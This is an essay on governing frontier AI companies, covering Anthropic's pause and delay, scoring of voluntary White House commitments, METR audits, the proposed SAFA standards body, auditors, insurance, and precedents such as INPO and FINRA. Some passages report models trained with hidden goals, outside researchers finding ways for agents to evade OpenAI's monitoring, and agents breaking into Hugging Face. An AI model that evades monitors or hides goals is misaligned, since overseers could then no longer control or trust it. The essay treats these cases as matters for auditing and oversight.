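Anthropic's best defence is that a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, an argument it repeated in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. This defence assumes that losing the lead adds more risk than the pause removes, which the invented numbers used earlier for a new lab can illustrate. If the lab has a 25% chance of leading, and the risk of disaster is 10% if it leads and 20% if a rival does, the overall risk is 17.5%. If a lone pause makes the lab's own models safer, cutting its risk to 6%, but also cuts its chance of leading to 10%, the overall risk rises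 to 0.10 × 6% plus 0.90 × 20%, or 18.6%.

The result changes easily, though. If the pause also made rivals slightly more careful, so that their risk fell from 20% to 18.8%, it would make no difference to the overall risk. If instead the lab were only slightly safer than its rivals, with a risk of 18% that the pause cut to 14%, pausing would make almost no difference (19.4% against 19.5%). So the defence works only for a lab that is much safer than its rivals and can't influence them by example, whereas Anthropic's founding argument was that it could influence them.

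### A delay that nobody had promised

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes him calling this a very substantial delay in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half the lead of a lab that is three months ahead. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also held back some releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model.

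Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved. Anthropic had gone public that month, and its shares rose about 7% after the announcement. This suggests that investors do not always punish caution, but the evidence is weak because rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough at Anthropic had spread over the weekend, and a six-week delay may be too short to worry shareholders.

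The delay shows that Anthropic's leaders will still give up time for safety when no rule forces them to. It doesn't replace the rule, because Amodei chose its length and can end it, and outsiders could not have counted on it beforehand.

Critics thought Amodei had offered far too little. He wants a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model can help develop the next one, but Anthropic is trying only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes for the sake of argument that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days, and less in practice, because older models could keep working during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the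 Frontier, Part 2"*, wants AI research to stop as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China, and to resume slowly only if the talks fail.

### How well companies keep promises to governments

Most companies have no trust or special board, but many have made pledges to governments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting limitations.

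Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions using the commitments' own wording, such as whether a company limited access to model weights to staff who needed it. They searched the companies' own documents up to the end of 2024, and two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the combinations and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

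Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well their public disclosures showed they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. Overall scores averaged 52%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. On securing model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. However, the preprint's table gives Palantir full marks on weights, which would raise that average to 23% and leave ten companies at zero.

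A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may do the work without describing it. The companies had not promised to publish anything except under their commitment on public reporting. Some secrecy about how they protect their weights is also sensible, since a detailed account would help a thief. But at least one company published something on each of the questions about weights, so the others could probably have said more.

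Other features of the method made companies look better than they were. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, in many cases because they made no such products. Leaving out that commitment lowers the average score to about 47%. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even when the company also did something that undermined it. The scores don't measure whether the pledges changed anything, because a company that tested its models before 2023 would score the same as one that started because of the pledge.

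Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the leading labs' industry association, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. Membership may encourage compliance, but the members are also the largest developers, with the most staff to write documents and the most public attention. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in July 2025, and Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for planning how to keep very capable AI under control.

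Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be specific, fit each company's role and let the public check compliance. The newest pledge, the Dumfries House Principles on AI, does badly by this standard. King Charles hosted its launch at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026. The principles call for AI to serve people and the environment, with fairly shared benefits and humans responsible for the most consequential decisions, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), published by the Ditchley Foundation, the charity that ran the discussions, lists Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the participants but names no signatories. The foundation says the principles are not meant as a regulatory system. They may still influence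 how executives talk about their duties, but nobody could score a company on "prudence at the frontier" without first deciding what that phrase required.

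## What can private standards bodies, auditors and insurers do for AI safety?

Private bodies have found serious faults in how leading labs monitor their own AI, and at least one lab has since closed a gap of the kind they found. None of these bodies can stop a company from releasing a model. Their influence depends on what they can see inside a company and what happens to a company that ignores them.

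### The bodies that exist

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing models, pays for some outside research, and has an agreement under which members share information about threats and weaknesses. Sharing helps when a trick that gets past one company's safeguards also works on the others'. But the Forum learns only what its members pass on, and it has no penalty for members that ignore its guidance.

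METR is a nonprofit that helped develop the idea behind Anthropic's safety policy. It tests models, mostly for the ability to work alone for long periods, and reviews the safety claims that labs publish. It accepts free model access and computing credits from labs but no payment for its evaluations, so it has less reason than an ordinary auditor to please the company it examines. The company still decides whether METR gets access, for how long, and how much it can publish.

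Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. AVERI works out what a good audit would involve and campaigns for every frontier lab to have one, but it doesn't conduct audits itself. Brundage and his colleagues have proposed a scale of assurance levels, from short examinations with limited access up to continuous checks designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive the auditor. The scale is useful because "audited" could otherwise refer to any of these levels.

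In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested how much access matters to an audit by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and failed. Four teams is a tiny sample, but the result is a good reason to distrust an audit that consists only of sending questions to a finished product.

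### What METR found when labs let it in

In October 2026 METR published two reviews that drew on non-public material. One assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. If so, the risk will rise as the models improve unless the safeguards improve too. METR also wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk.

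METR saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and they led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The other review examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to get around it, with deep access to how it worked. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that, when they started, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. It might have done so anyway, especially after its agents broke into Hugging Face, but a fault that outsiders found and a company then fixed is about the best evidence available that auditing reduces risk.

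Both labs invited METR in, so the sample is skewed toward labs with better monitoring. A lab with worse monitoring has more reason to refuse, and METR can do nothing about a refusal except mention it. Voluntary review is therefore least effective for the companies that most need it, and reaching them requires someone to impose consequences for refusing.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

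In July 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for US brokers, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would operate under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to compete with the labs for staff and pay for a lot of computing power. If its tests uncovered major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

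Hassabis wanted the body to be running within months. He told Axios that other lab leaders agreed with him at a high level (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Several welcomed the idea in public, and Peers' *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* lists Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella among them.

They agreed less about how much power the body should have. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) explains that Dario Amodei wanted something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block a model's release from its first day. Under Hassabis's plan, labs would begin by sharing their models voluntarily. This would let the body start sooner and learn how to test models before it has to forbid anything. But it may never get past the voluntary stage, and the federal half of the plan soon ran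 into trouble.

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea. By then the White House's draft order for a public-private body was stalling, and by late September the three companies were planning to go ahead alone. They tentatively named their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. 李 lists four tasks for it:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
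- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- turning the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices
- setting qualifications for auditors and the firms that employ them

The third task may be the most valuable. It is hard to tell whether a company has broken a vague promise, but if a standards body defined what "protecting model weights" requires, an auditor could at least check whether a company was doing it. Common rules for disclosing incidents would also help, since companies now choose their own wording and timing.

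Testing is the least settled part of the plan. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already examines some models, but some people in the working group doubt that it has the resources to keep up and want SAFA to add its own tests. Others have not agreed, and nobody has decided how CAISI and SAFA would divide the work.

A test in the last month before release would also miss accidents that happen earlier, such as the Hugging Face breach. SAFA could do more about these through its incident rules and its standards for auditors, who could look at how a lab runs its models internally, as METR did at OpenAI.

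The working group has considered some well-known people for SAFA's senior posts, though it had not approached all of them. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm a16z before advising the White House on AI from January 2025 to June 2026. The group also considered Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden.

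There are few candidates for scientific adviser. One is Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and another is Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject as well as anyone, but both would have conflicts of interest, because the body they advised would decide whether organisations like METR qualify as auditors and would set standards for OpenAI. Recusal would deal with individual decisions, but it would do less about the broader problem that the people who write the standards, those who apply them and those who must follow them know one another well.

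### Could SAFA make anyone obey?

SAFA's founders have not said how it would enforce its rules, as Stan notes. Even without a statute, members could sign a contract that lets SAFA inspect and fine them, and a court would enforce it like any other contract. But a member facing a large fine could leave. US brokerages can't avoid FINRA's rules by leaving, because federal law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong.

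Companies that AI developers depend on could discourage them from leaving SAFA. Large customers might refuse to buy uncertified models, or a cloud company might refuse to rent computing power to a developer outside SAFA. The second option is practical because Google owns one of the largest cloud businesses, but it would also strengthen suspicions that the leading labs want to use safety to hold back their competitors.

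Two days before OpenAI confirmed the joint project, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. Even fair rules would cost smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a lab with $20 billion in sales spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $200 million in sales spends 10%.

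The plan's partial answer is to cover only the most capable models. Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, and would come under the standards only if their models crossed a capability threshold set by SAFA. This spares small companies an expensive audit, but it also leaves out developers who might be nearly as dangerous. If SAFA's members account for 60% of the danger and its rules cut their part by 30%, the total falls by 18%. But if delays among the members then push customers towards outside developers, raising the outsiders' part from 40% to 45% of the original total, the total falls by only 13%.

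American antitrust law offers smaller rivals some protection. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable because committee members with ties to a manufacturer had suggested that a competitor's safety device violated the society's boiler code. Courts give federally supervised bodies such as FINRA some immunity from claims like this, but SAFA would probably lack it. Operating without government oversight would therefore make SAFA easier to launch but probably increase its legal risk if it enforced its standards. The open-source seats that Hassabis wanted on the board would also help protect smaller rivals, provided the people in them could see the evidence behind a standard and vote against it.

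### Auditors under the White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 is a simpler attempt to create a market for auditors. It is called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The second name is misleading because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

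The four layers fit on one page. By the account in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026), each company is to have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. These cover biological, chemical and cybersecurity dangers, including models that hack systems on their own.
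2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

Covering training is an improvement on most pre-release schemes. Reporting to the board committee matters too, because an auditor who reports only to the executives responsible for a fault can't do much if those executives decide not to fix it.

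However, the auditor only checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a lab designs a monitor to catch half of its agents' attempts to leave a test environment. If the monitor does catch half, the auditor can truthfully say that it is operating as intended. Deciding whether half is enough is a job for a standards body, which is one reason to want SAFA or something like it. The signatories have promised to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, but the body that is supposed to decide who is qualified to audit a frontier lab may not open until 2027.

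The auditors also report to the company's board and have no duty to tell the public or the government what they find. President Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors, and Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission. That matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which makes it the agency best placed to act when a company breaks a public promise.

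Opinions of the accord depend largely on what people would have wanted instead. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, considers it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. Basu reports that David Sacks declared that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord could be worth something as a way of getting outsiders into Meta and xAI, which have been less welcoming to them than Anthropic has. Its value won't be clear until the auditors have been inside for a while and one of them has reported something unwelcome.

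### Having the government license the checkers

A more ambitious family of proposals gives private checkers legal force. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, set out the idea in 2019 under the name "regulatory markets". It works like this:

1. The government decides which outcomes it wants, such as a maximum rate of some kind of accident, and leaves the methods open.
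2. It licenses private regulators that can show they are able to deliver those outcomes.
3. The law requires every developer to buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but lets the developer choose which one.
4. The regulators compete by finding cheaper and better ways of meeting the outcomes.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly.

This design is attractive because legislators would not have to understand AI in detail. The government would still need enough expertise to choose outcomes and check whether they are achieved.

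Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Government would still license the private bodies, but developers could choose whether to join, and those that earned certification would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. This replaces a legal duty with an incentive, which is easier to get through a legislature that dislikes mandates. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that a nonprofit called Fathom turned Ball's idea into model legislation, and describes how several legislatures have handled similar proposals. The private bodies in these proposals are usually called independent verification organisations, or IVOs.

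| Design | Must developers take part? | What certification gives them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets | Yes | Compliance with the law |
| Ball's private governance | No | Protection from suits over customers' misuse |
| California's SB 813 (failed in 2026) | No | A shield from tort liability |
| Connecticut's pilot (enacted in 2026) | No | Help in court, without a complete shield |
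| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress | Yes, if they are among the largest | Compliance with the law |

Connecticut's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, so the state could soon provide the first practical evidence on these questions. It is unlikely to provide much evidence about frontier models unless the largest labs decide that an advantage in Connecticut's courts is worth the effort.

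Ball's bargain weakens developers' incentive to do more than the certifier requires. Suppose an additional safeguard costs $5 million and would prevent $15 million of harm to people who could otherwise sue. A developer that faces those lawsuits will buy the safeguard, but one that is shielded from them has no financial reason to. The certifier's standard must therefore protect people at least as well as the threat of lawsuits would have, and must be updated as models change. Connecticut's weaker incentive avoids most of this problem because a certified company can still lose in court.

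### Referees whom the players hire

AI Frontiers' main objection to IVOs is that developers would typically choose and pay them. Competition normally rewards quality when buyers want it, but a developer may want a quick, cheap certificate, and the people a strict verifier would protect have no say in the choice.

A rough calculation shows when a verifier can afford to be honest. Suppose it has *n* clients of equal value and finds that one of them is unsafe. If it refuses to certify that client, the client goes elsewhere and the verifier loses one *n*th of its business. If it certifies the client anyway, there is a chance *q* that the government finds out and withdraws its licence, and then it loses everything. Honesty pays only if

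*q* > 1/*n*

A verifier with fifty clients will be honest if the government catches one in fifty bad certificates. But there are only about six leading American labs, so if three verifiers share them equally, each has two clients, and the government would have to catch more than half of all bad certificates to keep them honest. Ordinary accounting firms have thousands of clients, so auditors of frontier AI have a much weaker incentive to be honest than the comparison with accounting suggests.

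The reply is to stop developers from choosing their own verifiers. If a public body assigns verifiers and pays them from a common fund, a verifier loses no income by refusing to certify a developer. There is good evidence from a very different industry that this works. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire the auditors who checked their pollution, and the auditors kept reporting emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people re-measure a sample of the results. The auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

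Re-measuring the chimney smoke helped keep the auditors honest. Judging a frontier AI model is much harder than measuring smoke, and there is no equally clear reading to take a second time. The state could imitate re-measurement by giving each verifier a model with a planted fault, as Anthropic's researchers did in 2025, and withdrawing the licence of any verifier that kept missing such faults. This would also help with the main difficulty in Hadfield and Clark's design, which is that the government can't judge a regulator by its clients' record on disasters that happen once in a century, if at all.

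Assigning verifiers also has a drawback, because developers can't leave an incompetent one and verifiers no longer face the competition that was supposed to be the reason for using private bodies. As a compromise, the government could choose among verifiers according to how many planted faults they find, so that they compete to satisfy the government rather than developers.

### Making insurers pay for mistakes

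AI Frontiers instead prefers requiring developers to buy liability insurance. A verifier that passes a dangerous model may lose a client or a licence, but an insurer that underestimates the danger pays the victims out of its own capital, so it has a direct reason to assess the risk carefully. The insurer sets the premium, and can refuse cover or require particular safeguards first. The developer pays the premium and probably passes some of it on to customers.

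Insurance can give companies a reason to prevent damage they could not pay for themselves. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in assets and a 0.2% chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $20 million because it can't lose more than its assets. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year and halves the chance of an accident would reduce expected damage by $50 million a year but the developer's expected loss by only $10 million, so the developer won't buy it. If the developer must insure the whole $50 billion, and the insurer can see the safeguard and price it correctly, the safeguard cuts the developer's premium by $50 million a year, so the developer will buy it.

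An insurer would need access to $50 billion in capital to pay such a claim, and investors want to be paid for putting money at risk. If they want an extra 5% a year, the capital costs $2.5 billion annually, 25 times the expected damage. No private insurer is likely to offer such a policy at a price that a developer would pay. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new kinds of AI risk, 0.6% of the sum in this example. The following month it reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary policies.

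A smaller policy does much less to prevent disasters. If the policy in the example paid only the first $2 billion, the safeguard would save the insurer $2 million a year and the developer another $10 million, far less in total than the $30 million it costs. A policy of that size works well for ordinary accidents, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems, and some of the safeguards against those accidents would also help against worse ones.

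Insurers also base their prices on expected lawsuits rather than on harm, so they need to know who can sue an AI developer and for what. American law hasn't settled this. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face breach, and that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A few decided cases would help insurers set prices. A liability shield of the kind Ball proposes would instead reduce demand for insurance, because developers have little reason to insure against suits that nobody can bring. Legislators would have to choose between relying on insurers and relying on a shield.

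### Why a mutual?

Some advocates of compulsory insurance want a specialised mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The nuclear industry has one, and this arrangement has some advantages for AI.

Insurers usually set prices using thousands of past claims, but frontier AI has hardly any. A specialised insurer could collect incident records from every lab and hire a single team of good testers, who are scarce. A single mutual insurer would also avoid a version of the winner's curse, in which the insurer that most underestimates a risk offers the lowest price and wins the business. Competing insurers that know very little are especially prone to this, and their prices would reward the wrong developers.

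The members of a mutual also have a reason to watch one another. Suppose six labs each promise to pay $5 billion if any of them causes a disaster. Together they would have pledged $30 billion without having to leave that money idle in the meantime. If one lab's carelessness adds half a percentage point to its yearly chance of disaster, it costs each of the others an expected $25 million a year. That expected loss gives them a better motive to want strict inspectors in that lab than any in the White House accord.

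Six is a small number for pooling risk, however. The members hold similar assets and run similar models, and an AI disaster would probably destroy much of their market value just when they had to pay. A promise of $5 billion from a company whose shares have collapsed may not be worth much. The law could require members to set aside part of the money beforehand, but that would bring back some of the capital cost.

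If nobody may sell a frontier model without cover, and the incumbents own the only insurer as a mutual, they could also keep out a newcomer by refusing to insure it. A statute could require the mutual to accept any developer at a price that reflects its risk, with an appeal to a public regulator, though this safeguard would probably depend on who sat on the appeal panel. The insurance requirement would be harder to enforce against developers abroad who publish their weights for anyone to download, since there may be no sale to prohibit and no company in the country to charge.

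Only the state is left to cover damage beyond what any insurance pool can pay. Cristian Trout, who studies AI liability, suggested in 2024 that the government should act as insurer of last resort and charge developers a fee based on how risky they are. It would estimate that risk by surveying experts, using a payment scheme designed to reward honest answers, and could spend the fees on safety research. Even if the fees did not cover the cost of a catastrophe, they would be useful if careless labs paid enough more than careful ones to affect their behavior.

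## When has an industry policed itself successfully?

American nuclear power companies have come closest to policing themselves successfully. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that inspects every nuclear power plant in the country and once helped force out the managers of a badly run plant. But they did this under a federal regulator that could close their plants, so their record is weak evidence that an industry can police itself without the state.

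People who want AI companies to police themselves usually point to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) or to FINRA, on which Hassabis modelled his proposal. They mention the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme less often, though researchers have measured its effects more closely. All three can be compared by whom they cover, who can punish violations, what effects have been measured, and whether legislation followed.

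### FINRA's power comes from Congress

US brokers police themselves through FINRA, a private non-profit corporation, with the state's involvement. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and in 1938 Congress let brokers' associations register with the SEC and discipline their own members. FINRA's main predecessor registered in 1939.

Coverage is nearly complete because the law requires most brokerages to join FINRA. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) counts about 3,200 firms and 630,000 people. FINRA's board includes both industry and public representatives. The SEC examines FINRA's budget, pay and regulatory work, and Congress's auditors check how well the SEC does that.

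FINRA can fine or suspend members, expel firms and bar individuals from working for any member. In 2025 it expelled one firm and barred 187 people, or about one in 3,400. It expelled 19 firms in the previous five years, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. These figures don't show how well FINRA polices brokers, because few expulsions could mean that brokers behave well or that FINRA misses a lot, and there is no similar group of American brokers outside FINRA to compare them with.

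FINRA is also bringing fewer disciplinary actions. A law firm counted 431 in 2025, down from 552 in 2024, although total sanctions rose 77% to $154 million (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* offers some innocent explanations: a rising market produces fewer complaints, there are fewer brokerages to police, and FINRA now prefers that firms fix minor problems. Lawyers quoted in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) instead see "a significant reining-in" of enforcement.

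In the same year, FINRA gave its members $150 million in rebates, about twice as much as it imposed in fines. Its members gain directly when it collects more than it spends. The rebates aren't evidence that it went easy on anyone, because busy markets had raised its fee income.

Small brokerages complain that FINRA targets them because they can't afford to fight back. Kidd (2022) expects this kind of problem in *No Perfect Solutions for Market Imperfections*, arguing that an industry body uses the industry's knowledge better than officials can but is more likely to protect established firms from competition.

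Fraudsters can also exploit the limits of FINRA's authority. Bernard Madoff owned a brokerage that FINRA oversaw, but he ran his fraud through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no authority over. The SEC did oversee that business but missed the fraud despite repeated warnings.

Self-policing failed under a voluntary SEC scheme for the largest investment banks. In 2004 the SEC let these banks assess their own risks. Bear Stearns and others misjudged their exposure to the housing market, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the scheme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". This account comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill and studied self-policing in other industries.

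### How nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for strict federal standards and said the industry should also set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every American nuclear utility belongs to it. When the Deepwater Horizon commission studied INPO, the 26 member utilities had 104 reactors at 66 sites.

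The utilities had a strong motive to police one another. The country had other ways of making electricity, so another accident might have led it to close every nuclear plant. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes Walter McCarthy, who ran the utility Detroit Edison: "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the same idea.

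A rough calculation with invented stakes shows how strong this motive could be. Suppose each of the 26 utilities had $5 billion in plants that another accident would close. If one careless operator added a tenth of a percentage point to the yearly chance of an accident, the added risk would cost the other 25 together an expected $125 million a year, more than INPO's entire 2010 budget of $99 million.

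INPO inspects each site every two years:

1. Staff spend two weeks studying data that the plant has sent in advance.
2. A team of about 20 spends two weeks at the plant, where it examines maintenance, training and management and watches operators handle simulated emergencies. About a third of the team are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and a third come from other utilities just for this visit.
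3. The team takes another week or two to write its report and go over it with INPO's president.
4. INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5, and the plant sets out how it will fix any problems.

Once a year, INPO's president shows the utilities' chief executives the grade of every site at a private meeting. One chief executive described the method to Rees as "management by embarrassment". About 40% of sites get a 1, the best grade, and most of the rest get a 2. The chief executive of a site with a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, and INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

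Secrecy makes the inspectors more candid. INPO at first sent its reports to the whole industry. Rees noticed that they were tactful because chief executives worried about what might happen if the reports were frank. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's former chief executive, James Ellis, says that discussions became more open. The secrecy also means that people who live near a plant can't find out its grade.

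Insurance adds a financial penalty for poor ratings. The utilities own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own plants and the cost of interrupted power. Its staff can read INPO's grades, and it charges better-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would have to show that it had equivalent oversight and would probably lose its cover, and none has ever left. The insurer doesn't cover harm to a plant's neighbours, but a meltdown bad enough to threaten them would almost certainly wreck the plant too, so the insurer still has a financial reason to help prevent one.

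INPO's hardest test came at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, and its president met the owner's executives privately, but the problems continued. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), prompted by INPO's concerns, then ordered the plant to shut down. INPO convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the owner's plan for restarting the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

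More than three years passed between the first of those reports and the executives' departure, and it took a federal order to close the plant. INPO contributed expertise and the pressure of embarrassment. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO still meets the NRC four times a year and notifies it of serious problems at particular plants.

### Did INPO make nuclear plants safer?

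American reactors have run better since 1979. Taylor and Wolak report that the reactors produced less than 50% of their maximum output in the early 1970s and almost 91% in 2010. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that automatic emergency shutdowns had become much rarer and that the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level.

Taylor and Wolak also cite a 1996 statistical study of unplanned outages. The risk of an outage had been falling as plants gained experience, but it fell faster after Three Mile Island, and it fell most at the plants with the worst records. Industry pressure on those plants would produce this pattern, but so would stricter federal regulation or luck, since some of them had probably just had a bad run.

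INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but nobody can say how much, because several other things changed at the same time. Mergers and management contracts cut the number of companies operating reactors from 45 in 1995 to 25, so experienced operators took over more plants. State regulators began to reward output, as California did at Diablo Canyon from 1988, and many owners later sold power in competitive markets. The NRC also changed its own oversight after the accident. Every utility joined INPO, so there are no American non-members to compare them with.

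High output is also an imperfect sign of safety, because an operator can raise it by keeping a reactor running despite a fault. Taylor and Wolak worry about this in competitive markets. When they wrote, power that cost about $15 per megawatt-hour to make usually sold for $50 to $60, but the price reached $3,000 in Texas in the summer of 2011. At $55, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $40,000 an hour above its running costs. At $3,000, it earns almost $3 million an hour, which gives the operator a strong reason to postpone a repair.

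INPO has also missed at least one serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Neither INPO nor federal inspectors had caught the damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both for inspecting some plants too leniently, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it.

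### Responsible Care had rules but no penalties

The chemical industry had a similar motive. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made a programme called Responsible Care compulsory for its members.

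Responsible Care listed more than 100 management practices. It told companies to keep reducing their waste but didn't say by how much. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but, by 2000, had never done so for breaking the code.

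The programme's weakness became clear when *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members. The study used the reports on toxic emissions that American factories must file with the federal government. Its data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit. They counted a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than that.

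Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members. Members cut their emissions no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some statistical models. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, so the programme would have looked successful to anyone who examined only its members. Lenox later attributed the industry's improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

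King and Lenox were cautious about the finding that members improved more slowly, which lost statistical significance when they controlled for fixed differences between firms. Members may also have reported emissions more carefully or already made the easy cuts. The finding that the programme did not speed up members' improvement is more secure. The scholars attribute this to the badge acting as a "smoke screen" that made careful and careless companies look alike to outsiders.

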